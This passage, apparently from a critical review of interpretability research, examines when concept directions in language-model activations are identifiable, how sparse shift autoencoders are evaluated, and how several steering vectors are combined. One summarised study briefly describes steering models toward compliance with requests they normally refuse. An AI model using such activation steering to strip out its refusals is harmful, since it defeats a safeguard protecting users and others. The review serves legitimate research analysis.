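Methods with similar guarantees require different information from the researcher. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) proves that concepts can be recovered from sufficiently diverse data. Joshi and colleagues describe the data used in that paper as concept-conditional, meaning that the researcher divides it by concept, for example into separate collections of texts in different languages. The method recovers the linear subspaces that represent the concepts, but only up to linear transformations. This guarantee resembles Proposition 1 more than Proposition 2, even though the method requires information about the concepts that sparse shift autoencoders do not need.

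*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's behaviour as supervision. In the main example, the model reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The answer tends to be yes for lawyers and no for painters. For middle-income occupations, it is more often yes for men than for women. This produces four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender. The researcher sorts the biographies by the model's answers and doesn't need to label either concept.

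For each concept, there must be two classes such that changing that concept alone can move some example from one class to the other, while changing any other single concept never can. Gender, for example, separates middle-income men from middle-income women. The class probabilities must also follow a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of each probability is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a term shared by all classes.

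The method learns a small representation that predicts the class, and looks for examples from two classes whose representations differ in only one entry. Prediction alone recovers the concepts up to an affine transformation (an invertible matrix and an offset). If changing one true concept changes only one learned entry, the corresponding column of the matrix has only one non-zero entry. If this holds for every concept, the method recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling.

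Training may match the wrong examples. To rule this out, Goyal and colleagues choose another example with particular concept values and derive a contradiction. But their stated assumptions do not guarantee that the class contains such an example, so the proof also seems to require sufficiently varied classes.

In a test with real biographies and simulated answers, the method reached a mean correlation coefficient of 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B. Training only to reconstruct the input and predict the class gave 0.54, and an existing sparse autoencoder gave 0.51. Goyal and colleagues chose the settings by how well the representation separated the known concepts on validation data, which requires knowing the concepts. For a study of refusals, where no true concepts were available, they reused these settings and grouped prompts by how likely the model was to refuse. They interpret the two learned dimensions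 as harmfulness and topic.

Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work. Their encoder is a nonlinear network that compresses the activation and discards information irrelevant to the behaviour. It can measure a concept, but it has no decoder column to add to an activation. A sparse shift autoencoder has such columns. However, it requires the researcher to form pairs in advance, and it has no behaviour label to show which recovered concepts matter for a particular task.

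### What behaviour alone can determine

Venkatesh and Kurapath's negative result is about whether the model's outputs determine a steering vector, whereas Joshi and colleagues learn from activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof uses vectors v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, where the matrix J relates small changes in the activation to changes in next-token scores.

This proof has a gap. J depends on the prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath define two steering vectors as equivalent only if they have the same effect on every prompt. So the same v₀ would have to satisfy Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt, and there may be no such v₀ even if each prompt has a vector that works for it. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that these vectors exist because J has low effective rank, but this means that some directions have little effect, not necessarily none.

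Their experiments are still relevant to anyone who judges steering vectors by behaviour. For five traits in two models, they compared the difference of means with the direction in which the activations of the same prompts varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores of texts steered with them differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors were more than 120 degrees apart, but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

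Similar scores are evidence that two vectors are equivalent only if both clearly change the trait compared with no steering, because two ineffective vectors would also score similarly. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested adding 50 random perpendicular directions to each steering vector. The average difference exceeded their threshold of 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama, so the equivalence did not hold for every trait. They conclude that reliable interpretation needs structural constraints as well as behavioural tests. The sparsity budget is one such constraint, but its guarantee depends on the structure that Joshi and colleagues assume, starting with linearity.

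### Concepts that are not single directions

The proof needs less linearity than the formula z = Ac suggests. Suppose concepts outside V affect the activation in an arbitrary nonlinear way but do not interact with the varying concepts. Then

z = A_V c_V + h(c_rest),

where c_rest contains the concepts that stay the same within each pair. Subtraction removes h, and the rest of the proof goes through unchanged. The days of the week may lie on a circle, for example, without affecting the recovery of language and gender, as long as no pair changes the day. What would invalidate the proof is a direction for gender that depended on the day or on the language.

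Joshi and colleagues also show that two common meanings of linearity are equivalent in their setting. If concepts enter the activation linearly, changing a concept adds a fixed vector. Conversely, if every concept change adds a fixed vector whatever the starting point, the activation must be an affine function of the concepts. This equivalence clarifies what the assumption means, but it is not evidence that language models satisfy it.

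Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that it often fails for concepts that vary continuously. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found curved arrangements for age, temperature, days and colours, with similar values close together. When they steered along these curves, for example from the average activation for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of the related output tokens changed smoothly. The curves are therefore not just a by-product of how they plotted the activations.

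Bhalla and colleagues' alternative model describes an activation as a sum of points from several manifolds, which are low-dimensional curves or surfaces. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray from the origin. They do not claim that networks satisfy the general model exactly, and they leave open whether "manifold" is strictly the right term.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can represent a curve in two ways. A small group of features can span the space that contains the whole curve, with the same features active at every point. Or different features can each cover a short stretch, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. In their tests with artificial data, groups of features spanned each manifold best when about four features were active. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared features, and with more, many of the active features were redundant.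 In real dictionaries, they found an untidy mixture of both forms. This could explain why different training runs find different features, since the same curve has many equally good tilings. It could also explain some steering failures, because a long step along a feature that fits only one stretch leaves the curve.

A sparse shift autoencoder would not solve this problem. In a simplified case, the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle in a plane. Two coordinates describe the circle, so the linearity assumption can hold if we count each coordinate as a concept. But most changes of day alter both coordinates, and the changes in each coordinate take only a few fixed values, so the density condition fails. The choice of coordinates is also arbitrary, since rotated coordinates describe the circle equally well.

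Proposition 1 still recovers the plane if the pairs include enough different changes of day. Within the plane, the budget favours columns parallel to lines between days. The 21 pairs of days lie along only seven directions, with three pairs for each. A dictionary with two of these directions as columns needs one active entry for six of the pairs and two for the other 15, an average of 12/7. This is the lowest average for any two columns, but 21 dictionaries achieve it, so different training runs may arrive at different ones.

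The limit noted earlier, that no single direction moves every day forward by one, applies to all of them. To move every day forward by one, an experimenter has to choose the vector according to the starting day or rotate the activation within the plane.

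## How well concepts are recovered and steered in experiments

Joshi and colleagues tested whether trained sparse shift autoencoders recover concepts, both on artificial data with known concepts and on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. They separately measured how well the learned dimensions match the concepts and how well a decoder column steers.

### The mean correlation coefficient

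To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), one first takes the absolute correlation between every learned dimension and every true one. Suppose the results for two concepts are:

| | Language | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Learned feature 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Learned feature 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Pairing feature 1 with language and feature 2 with gender gives an average of (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 0.90, and the opposite pairing gives 0.275. The MCC is the higher average, 0.90. With more dimensions, a standard assignment algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing. Using correlations makes the MCC independent of the features' scale, taking absolute values makes it independent of their sign, and searching over pairings makes it independent of their order. Scale, sign and order are exactly what the theorem leaves undetermined.

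The MCC stays above zero even when features separate the concepts poorly. In the dictionary rotated by 45 degrees, each feature is an equal mixture of language and gender. If the two concepts are uncorrelated and vary equally, all four correlations between features and concepts are 0.71, and so is the MCC. For two concepts, a score around 0.7 can therefore result from complete mixing or from noise in features that each represent a single concept.

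When the true concepts are unknown, Joshi and colleagues compare training runs with each other, using all ten pairs from five random seeds. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two ordinary sparse autoencoders must nearly match, concept by concept. One condition is that for every concept, there are two sets of jointly active features that share only that concept. Like a high MCC between seeds, this result shows that the autoencoders agree, but not that they have recovered the true concepts.

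### Artificial data

For the artificial data, Joshi and colleagues generated the concept shifts. In each pair, some concepts changed by random amounts drawn from a uniform distribution and the others stayed the same. They then multiplied the shifts by a dense matrix to get the differences between activations. They compared their method with an affine autoencoder, which has the same architecture but no sparsity constraint.

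| Varying concepts | Most changes in one pair | SSAE | Affine autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.873 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.835 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.993 | 0.769 |

These scores compare the learned shifts with the true ones, so they are direct evidence of recovery. They also show that the sum of absolute values can substitute for the count, even when a pair may change seven of ten concepts. But the data were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, including linearity and changes of continuously varying size. The experiment therefore tests the training procedure, but not whether a language model's activations meet those assumptions.

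### Word pairs and agreement between runs

The tests on language models use mostly small sets of word pairs. One set translates the names of household objects from English to French, and another changes gender, as in "king" and "queen". A third set, BINARY, changes gender, language or both. A fourth, CORR, pairs professions in English with their French or German equivalents. Its two concepts are English–French and English–German, and each pair is meant to change only one of them. (One of the published examples, "headmaster" and "headmistress", changes neither.)

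So of these four sets, only BINARY contains pairs that differ in more than one concept, which is the situation the method was designed for. When only one concept varies, the method has no other concept to separate it from. The first two sets vary a single concept, and Joshi and colleagues also count only one, truthfulness, in their pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly. Each of those pairs shows the same question with a false answer and with the correct one.

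The first version of the paper tested these sets on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, along with CAT, the set of phrases that combine shapes, colours and objects. Joshi and colleagues also repeated the test after multiplying all activations by a dense invertible matrix, to mix the concepts further. The scores measure agreement between seeds:

| Dataset | SSAE | Affine | SSAE, extra mixing | Affine, extra mixing |
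|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.877 |
| Gender | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| BINARY | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.990 | 0.796 |
| CORR | 0.991 | 0.928 | 0.990 | 0.630 |
| CAT | 0.906 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.546 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.952 | 0.885 | 0.932 | 0.751 |

On BINARY, the affine autoencoder scored 0.936 even though its loss does not favour pure concept directions over mixtures. Its runs evidently tended to reach similar solutions. The SSAE's score of 0.991 is therefore only weak evidence that its columns are pure.

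The extra mixing hardly affected the SSAE but made the affine autoencoder's runs diverge. Joshi and colleagues suggest that Llama's activations may already separate some concepts, which would have helped the affine autoencoder before the mixing. Alternatively, the mixing matrix may have stretched the data unevenly and made gradient descent less reliable.

How the settings were chosen also favours the SSAE in this comparison. Joshi and colleagues chose its sparsity budget and learning rate by the UDR score, the median MCC between seeds, and then reported the mean MCC between seeds. The affine autoencoder has no sparsity budget to tune. The chosen budgets were 0.1 for the language set and 0.2 for BINARY, while the true average numbers of changes are 1 and 1.33, which confirms that the budget on the sum of absolute values cannot be read as a number of concepts.

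CAT is nominally the hardest test, but its 135 contrasts span at most 27 independent directions, so the theorem does not apply. The MCC of 0.906 shows that the runs agreed well on some way of dividing up the differences, and much better than the affine runs did, but not that they recovered 135 true directions. The ICML version omits CAT from its score tables.

### Comparisons with ordinary sparse autoencoders and probes

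The ICML version compares the SSAE with ordinary sparse autoencoders and with linear probes, which learn from concept labels. On Gemma-2-2B, the SSAE's clearest advantage was on CORR, where it scored 0.905 and the public GemmaScope dictionary scored 0.576. The SSAE and the ordinary autoencoders were nearly tied on TruthfulQA and on a dataset about refusing requests. The probe was ahead on refusal, the biographies and sycophancy. On sycophancy, it scored 1.00 and the SSAE scored 0.71.

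The gaps were smaller on Pythia-70M. The table below includes PythiaSAE, an existing dictionary for that model, and the best of three ordinary autoencoders (ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU) that Joshi and colleagues trained themselves:

| Dataset | SSAE | PythiaSAE | Best newly trained SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.742 | 0.732 | 0.706 | 0.717 |
| Gender | 0.731 | 0.720 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
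| BINARY | 0.720 | 0.709 | 0.672 | 0.688 |
| CORR | 0.709 | 0.697 | 0.549 | 0.577 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.663 | 0.714 |
| Sycophancy | 0.430 | 0.493 | 0.474 | 0.983 |
| Refusal | 0.478 | 0.415 | 0.455 | 0.567 |
| Biographies | 0.792 | 0.752 | 0.772 | 0.946 |

On the four word sets, the SSAE leads PythiaSAE by about 0.01, but its scores have standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07, so the two are tied. Joshi and colleagues point to CORR as the set with the largest separation, but that separation is from the newly trained autoencoders and the probe, not from PythiaSAE. The SSAE's lead on the biographies is also well within its standard deviation of 0.16. The lead over PythiaSAE is clearer on TruthfulQA and refusal, but on sycophancy the SSAE had the lowest score of all the methods.

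The newly trained autoencoders may have been weak baselines. The ReLU and JumpReLU versions used a fixed sparsity weight of only 10⁻⁶ and reconstructed their data almost perfectly, so the sparsity penalty may have had little effect. The TopK version always kept 32 features, whereas Joshi and colleagues tuned the SSAE for each dataset.

The probe does far better than the SSAE on sycophancy and the biographies but worse on all four word sets. The worse results are surprising because the probe learns from labels, but it may have overfitted, as each set has only about 100 to 200 word pairs. These results give little reason to prefer an SSAE for detecting a known concept when enough labelled examples exist.

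Mixing is probably not the main cause of the SSAE's score of 0.720 on BINARY, although complete mixing would give a similar score of 0.71. The SSAE scores hardly higher on the language and gender sets, which each have only one varying concept. Something else, such as noise or a poor linear fit in this small model, must limit the correlations on those two sets, and it may also limit them on BINARY.

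### Steering measured by cosine similarity

To test steering, Joshi and colleagues used held-out pairs that differ in one concept. They added the decoder column for that concept to the activation z of the first text and compared the result with the activation z̃ of the second:

cos(z + wₖ, z̃).

A cosine of 1 means the steered activation points in the same direction as the target. In the first version, the SSAE had a higher MCC and a higher cosine than the affine autoencoder, and small differences in MCC sometimes came with large differences in cosine. On Pythia-70M, the SSAE had the highest cosine on every dataset, and its advantage was largest on CORR.

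The columns also worked on kinds of words they were not learned from. The language set contains household objects, BINARY contains people and animals, and CORR contains professions. An English–French column learned on one kind of word brought activations for another kind closer to their French targets than the comparison methods did. This supports the idea that the same vector moves a concept whatever the text is about. The tests used only single words in the same two languages, so they do not show whether the column would translate a sentence.

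Cosine similarity is a weak test for side effects of steering. Suppose the activation is (10, 0, 0) and the target is (10, 3, 0), where the second entry represents language and the third gender. Their cosine is 0.958 before any steering. Adding a perfect language vector, (0, 3, 0), raises it to 1. Adding (0, 3, 1), which moves gender a third as far as language, still gives 0.995. A high cosine is therefore hard to interpret without the value for the unsteered activation, and a cosine just below 1 can accompany a substantial change in another concept.

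The same problem affects comparisons between layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the cosine was highest at the last layer and almost as high around layers 13 to 15, with lower values in between. Joshi and colleagues note that other steering experiments also work well in the middle layers. But two related texts may have more similar activations at some layers than at others even without steering, so the curve alone does not show which layer is best to steer. It does suggest that the method is not limited to the last layer, where the theory of linear representations is strongest.

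In all these tests, Joshi and colleagues add one column at a time, and they never try to change language and gender together by adding two columns to the same activation.

### Larger codes agree less and steer better

When Joshi and colleagues gave the SSAE more features than varying concepts, its MCC fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the four word sets, and from 0.93 to 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Yet the larger codes produced steering vectors with higher cosine similarities on every dataset. This reverses the pattern in the comparison between methods, where higher MCC went with better steering.

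Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is not sufficient for choosing between models and say it is unclear whether the lower scores mean that the features mix concepts more. A simpler explanation is that the MCC averages over all matched features, while steering uses only one column per concept. Surplus features don't correspond to a concept of their own, so they can differ from run to run without affecting the useful ones. If two concept features had a correlation of 1 between runs and eight surplus features had a correlation of 0.65, the MCC would be 0.72.

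A larger code also offers more columns to choose from. If the experimenter picks the column that best fits a concept, the best of a thousand columns will usually be closer to the target than a single available column, even if most of the thousand are useless. Reporting agreement between runs for only the columns used in steering would help distinguish these effects from real mixing.

The two sets of scores may also come from different data. The MCCs for the smaller code match, to three decimals, those in the first version for Llama activations with extra mixing. If the larger codes were learned from unmixed activations, the two sets differ in their data as well as in the number of features.

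Joshi and colleagues were more optimistic about larger codes in the first version of their paper. On CAT, they found that the SSAE remained reasonably consistent as they increased the number of features, while the affine autoencoder's MCC fell sharply. But CAT already had far more features than independent directions, so adding more is a different test from giving hundreds of features to a dataset with one or two concepts.

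### What the steered model writes

In the first version, Joshi and colleagues say they designed their experiments to validate the theorem. They call for harder tasks, more complex datasets, tests on generated text and a treatment of categorical concepts that does not reduce them to binary contrasts. They also warn against overclaiming safety benefits. The ICML version adds text generated with the gender column from the biographies.

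They added this column at four strengths and generated three continuations per prompt. Without steering, every continuation about a chief executive entering a boardroom and about a physicist working late used male pronouns. The table gives the number of continuations, out of three, in which female words predominated:

| Strength | Chief executive | Physicist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
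| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

The column clearly affects gender in the output, and the effect mostly grows with strength. The errors help show what it changes. At strength 1, one continuation says the executive "sheathed her knife in the corner" and then calls the same person "he". At strength 5, a continuation about the physicist begins with "sheathe the sun in silence" and also continues with "He". Steering probably made the model write "she" as the next token, which the model then completed as "sheathed" or "sheathe" before returning to a male character. Another continuation at strength 5 switches to Japanese and begins with the Japanese word for "she".

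These cases suggest that the column makes a female pronoun more likely as the next word more directly than it changes the gender of the person described. An automatic count of female pronouns would also treat ungrammatical continuations as successes.

The exact numbers mean little because there are only three continuations per setting. In the published samples, steering affects the intended concept, but Joshi and colleagues do not measure whether it also changes other properties of the person, such as age or seniority.

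### A follow-up with several labelled concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closest to a replication in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, although two of them, Joshi and Sridhar, also worked on the SSAE paper. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences labelled for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The labels let them compare features with known concepts and measure how steering affected each concept. They could also make two concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often by choosing which sentences to repeat.

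On both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, SSAEs had the best or nearly the best MCC among the sparse autoencoders. They outperformed publicly available dictionaries on Pythia but not on Gemma. Linear probes scored substantially higher than all the autoencoders until the correlation between the two concept values reached about 0.9. This version of MCC is slightly more lenient because it uses the best feature for each concept value without requiring a one-to-one match.

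The SSAE's score stayed level even when the correlation was 1.0. Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts this, but the proof excludes concepts that always change together, and they acknowledge that no method can separate such concepts without further assumptions. The identifiability guarantee therefore cannot explain the level score.

For the steering test, they selected the feature that correlated most with each concept value and set it to five times its largest activation in the training data. Probes at the final layer then measured how far the log-odds of every concept value changed. The selectivity of a feature is

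change in the target / sum of changes in the values of other concepts,

using absolute changes. A selective feature has a high value, and 1 means that all the side effects together are as large as the intended effect.

| Model and correlation | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | SSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-70M, 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
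| Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Averaged over the selected features, the SSAE was less selective than the TopK autoencoder in all four cases, despite its good MCC. Its best features did better, with selectivities between 0.50 and 1.29, so it steered some concepts much more cleanly than others.

The averages look worse than they are because the denominator adds up changes in many values. For a past-tense feature, it includes nine values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.37 means that the side effects total 2.7 times the intended change, or an average of about 30% per value. Related values also tend to change together, since a sentence that becomes more passive becomes less active. Still, side effects of 30% are far from the theorem's result, in which each column changes only one concept.

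Mueller and colleagues conclude that correlational scores such as MCC do not predict selective steering. The way they chose features may partly explain this result. Arad and colleagues found that a feature that detects a concept in the input may be poor at producing it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore also tried choosing features by using gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the output.

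Another possible reason is that each concept was spread over several features. Most features predicted only one concept, but a probe for a concept generally needed about ten features to reach its full accuracy. If so, the top feature represents only part of the concept, and a large change to it may move the activation in a direction that never occurs in ordinary text.

Clamping a feature also suits an SSAE less well than an ordinary autoencoder, because the SSAE's encoder was trained on differences between activations and may encode a single activation unreliably. Adding the decoder column directly would avoid this problem, but it would remove side effects only if the column represented a single concept.

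## Changing several concepts at once in a language model

The identifiability theorem of Joshi and colleagues also has a consequence for adding several steering vectors together. Under Proposition 2, every decoder column is a multiple of one true concept direction. If we number the concepts in the order of the columns, we can write column k as wₖ = λₖaₖ. For any weights αₖ, linearity then gives

z + Σₖ αₖwₖ = Ac + Σₖ αₖλₖAeₖ = A(c + Σₖ αₖλₖeₖ).

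The right-hand side is the activation of a text in which each chosen concept k has changed by αₖλₖ and every other concept is unchanged. Because the columns of A_V are linearly independent, no other combination of changes in the varying concepts would have the same effect.

This additive rule follows directly from the theorem, but the experiments on sparse shift autoencoders did not test it. The rule also relies on all of the theorem's assumptions, including linearity. Because the theorem leaves the scales λₖ unknown, the experimenter still has to calibrate each weight separately.

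### Overlapping directions and apparent interference

The additive rule needs concept directions that are linearly independent, but they don't have to be perpendicular. Take two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and add each with weight 4:

4a₁ + 4a₂ = (4, 0) + (2, 3.46) = (6, 3.46).

Each concept has changed by 4. But measuring the first concept by its dot product with a₁ gives 6, and measuring the second by its dot product with a₂ also gives 6. Each vector seems to have strengthened the other's concept because the dot product with a₁ counts half of every movement along a₂ as movement along a₁, and vice versa. Adding only 4a₂ would seem to raise the first concept by 2, even though that concept had not changed.

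A correct measurement has to cancel the overlap. Solving (6, 3.46) = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ gives x₁ = x₂ = 4. Taking the dot product of (6, 3.46) with r₁ = (1, −0.58), which is perpendicular to a₂, also gives x₁ = 4. So a₁ is the right vector for changing the first concept and r₁ is the right one for reading it, an example of the distinction Yao and colleagues draw.

If the model's later layers also use a₁ to read the concept, they would make the same error on ordinary texts that contain both concepts, because the steered activation is the same as the activation of such a text. The model will therefore process the steered activation as it has learned to process those texts.

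### Interference that affects the output

Other kinds of interference do change what the model writes. One occurs when the column for one concept also contains part of another concept's direction. Suppose the columns for language and gender each contain 0.3 of the direction for formality. Adding either column with weight 4 moves formality by 1.2, which may go unnoticed, but adding both moves it by 2.4. If the columns contain formality with opposite signs, the side effects cancel, and the joint intervention looks cleaner than either one alone.

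The total change can also be too large, even if every direction is pure. Two perpendicular vectors of length 4 have a sum of length 5.7, and at a cosine of 0.5 the length is 6.9. With five such vectors, it is 8.9 if they are perpendicular and 15.5 if every pair has a cosine of 0.5. Length matters because most current language models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. If an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to both a₁ and a₂, adding 4a₁ increases its length to 10.8. Rescaling then shrinks everything else in the activation by 7%, including concepts that nobody meant to change. Adding 4a₁ + 4a₂, where a₁ and a₂ have a cosine of 0.5, increases the length to 12.2, and everything else shrinks by 18%.

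The later layers are also nonlinear, so their response to two changes together may differ from the sum of their responses to each. This isn't a problem if the steered activation resembles one that a real text would produce, because the model then responds as it would to that text. But joint steering is most useful for combinations that are rare in text, such as the eloquent mathematics that Turner and colleagues imagined, and the model's response to these is hard to predict. Linearity can also fail in the steered layer. If the direction for gender depends on the language, a gender vector learned from English texts may be wrong after the language vector is added.

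### Adding vectors made separately

The simplest method is to make one vector per concept and add them all. Early results with this method were mixed. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues found that summing several vectors into one was largely unsuccessful, according to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026). Stolfo and colleagues later combined two instruction-following constraints by adding each vector at a different layer, but tested this on only one model and a few prompts. Kang and colleagues suspected that the failures came from badly chosen layers and strengths.

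They computed difference-of-means vectors for three attributes: the language of the answer (ten languages), its conciseness, and compliance with requests the model would normally refuse. They scaled every vector to length 1 and tried four layers and five strengths for each attribute in two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The language vectors worked best at the earliest of the four layers, and the vectors for the other two attributes generally worked best at the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6.

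Each combination received three or four scores between 0 and 1. The language score is the share of answers that a classifier assigns to the target language with more than 95% probability. The conciseness score is the average reduction in length compared with the unsteered answer. A language model judged whether each answer was relevant and coherent, and a safety classifier measured compliance. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the relevant scores.

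Steering language and compliance together beat prompting on average in all four models, and so did steering all three attributes. Prompting could achieve both language and conciseness, and it generally did better than steering them together. This last comparison is the most informative about composition, because prompting is a weak baseline whenever compliance is one of the aims. Models often refuse such requests however the prompt is worded, and Kang and colleagues mention that frequent refusals made the prompted answers unusually short.

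The overall score also makes it hard to tell whether a single answer had both properties, because they average each quantity over all answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose all the answers are relevant, but half are in German and at full length, while the other half are in English and 80% shorter. The language score is then 0.5, the conciseness score 0.4 and the relevance score 1, which gives an overall score of 0.55 although no answer is both German and concise. AxBench avoids this problem by combining the scores for each answer separately.

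Fluency may also have suffered. One of the paper's examples of successful joint steering is a short German answer about vaccination that translates as "No infection: No illness, no pain". It gets the grammatical gender wrong twice in one sentence, and the relevance judge had no instruction to penalise such errors.

Kang and colleagues found that the vectors for the three attributes were nearly perpendicular, and they suggest that this may be necessary for combining them. Language and conciseness, the less successful pair, had a slightly positive cosine in late layers. The evidence is thin because they compared very few combinations, and the overlap appears in late layers, while they added the vectors in early and middle ones. The additive rule also gives no reason to expect that the vectors must be perpendicular. Independent directions can be combined at any angle, although overlap makes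 the total change longer and dot products misleading.

### Choosing the strength for each token

A fixed sum changes every token's activation by the same amount, whether or not the token has anything to do with the concept. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, instead learn how strongly to apply each vector to each token of the prompt. Their method, MAT-Steer, replaces an activation z by

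z + Σₜ Gₜ(z)θₜ, with Gₜ(z) = σ(uₜ · z + bₜ),

where θₜ is the steering vector for attribute t. The gate Gₜ takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds an offset and uses the sigmoid function σ to turn the result into a number between 0 and 1. A word that might prompt a biased answer should have a high gate for bias, and a word such as "the" should have gates near zero.

Training uses texts that show the desired or undesired side of each attribute. The main loss term encourages the steered activations of undesired texts to match the activations of desired texts in distribution, so the texts need not come in pairs. One penalty keeps the gates near zero on desired texts, and another encourages most gates to be near zero on undesired ones. A third penalises the squared cosine between any two steering vectors. After steering, the method rescales each activation to its original length.

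Nguyen and colleagues trained vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias together. The table shows the accuracy in percent of Llama-3.1-8B on a multiple-choice test for each attribute. LITO is an earlier steering method:

| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen (toxicity) | BBQ (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.32 | 51.26 | 56.46 |
| LITO | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
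| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

All three attributes improved with the same set of vectors, but each test measures only one attribute, so the results do not show how often an answer was truthful, harmless and unbiased at once. A second experiment steered up to five qualities of longer answers, such as helpfulness and coherence, and GPT-4o scored every answer on all five. MAT-Steer won 55.8% of comparisons with LITO and 67.6% of comparisons with a baseline that put examples in the prompt. A win required only a higher average over the five qualities, so an answer could win despite being worse on one of them.

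Nguyen and colleagues come closest to measuring how much an additional aim reduces performance on the others. When they added a fourth task, answering science questions, average performance on the first three fell by 0.32% with MAT-Steer, 1.12% with LITO and 2.74% with fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt it fell by only 0.14%, but accuracy on the new task was 73.4%, compared with 77.5% for MAT-Steer. The 0.32% drop is small, but it does not include any loss from steering the first three attributes together. Measuring that would require a comparison with vectors trained for each attribute alone.

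The gates did distinguish toxic text from neutral text. The average gate for toxicity was 0.61 on toxic sentences from another dataset and 0.08 on neutral ones, while the gates for the other attributes stayed at 0.14 and 0.12. How much choosing tokens contributes to accuracy is less clear. In a comparison of ways to choose them, steering every token gave 58.09% on TruthfulQA and MAT-Steer gave 61.94%. But the unsteered accuracies in that comparison are identical to those published elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, while the MAT-Steer results are those for Llama. If the rows come from different models, the difference of almost four points does not measure the benefit of choosing tokens.

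The penalty on cosines is meant to prevent conflict, but it can cause mixing when the true directions overlap. In the earlier example, the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to a₁ is (0, 1), which equals 1.15a₂ − 0.58a₁. Suppose an experimenter adds a₁ and this vector, each with weight 4. The intervention looks balanced because its dot product with each vector is 4, but the concepts have moved by 1.7 and 4.6. Nguyen and colleagues use a soft penalty with a small weight, which allows some overlap, and say this helps when attributes are similar in meaning. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 61.94% to 59.69%. They report this ablation only for truthfulness, so it is unclear whether the penalty reduced conflicts between attributes or improved the truthfulness vector in some other way.

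### Learning the combination jointly

Gates vary the strength of a vector but not its direction. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, let the direction vary too. Their method, K-Steering, trains one small neural network to classify activations by attribute. For a chosen set of target attributes, let F(z) be the average of the classifier's scores for them before these are converted into probabilities. The steered activation is

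z + α∇F(z),

where the gradient ∇F(z) is the direction in which this average rises fastest. Attributes to avoid enter F with a minus sign. With a linear classifier the gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would add a fixed vector. With a nonlinear one it depends on z, so the same two targets can lead to different changes in different contexts.

To test the method, Oozeer and colleagues built one dataset with six conversational tones and another with ten styles of debate. They steered three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters towards one, two or three attributes at a time. For comparison, they also steered with the average of the target attributes' difference-of-means vectors. For every method and combination, they used a binary search to find the largest strength at which GPT-4o-Mini still judged the text coherent. K-Steering had the best result in every case except one,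 which was a tie. With three tones in Llama-3.2-3B, the averaged vectors did worse than no steering at all.

However, the success measure cannot show that the attributes appeared together. It is the average probability that a second classifier, which reads the model's final layer, gives to the target attributes. Oozeer and colleagues describe this classifier as ending in a softmax, which makes the probabilities of all attributes sum to 1. With two targets, the highest possible average is therefore 0.5. A text gets this score whether the classifier gives all its probability to one target tone or splits it equally between the two. With three targets the maximum falls to 0.33, so the scores also do not show how much is lost by steering three attributes instead of one.

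As a check, the researchers picked the combinations for which the classifier's scores differed most between K-Steering and the averaged vectors, and asked a language model which texts showed the target attributes more strongly. Its answers matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 cases. Chance alone would produce at least ten matches about 15% of the time, so this is weak support, especially since these were the clearest cases.

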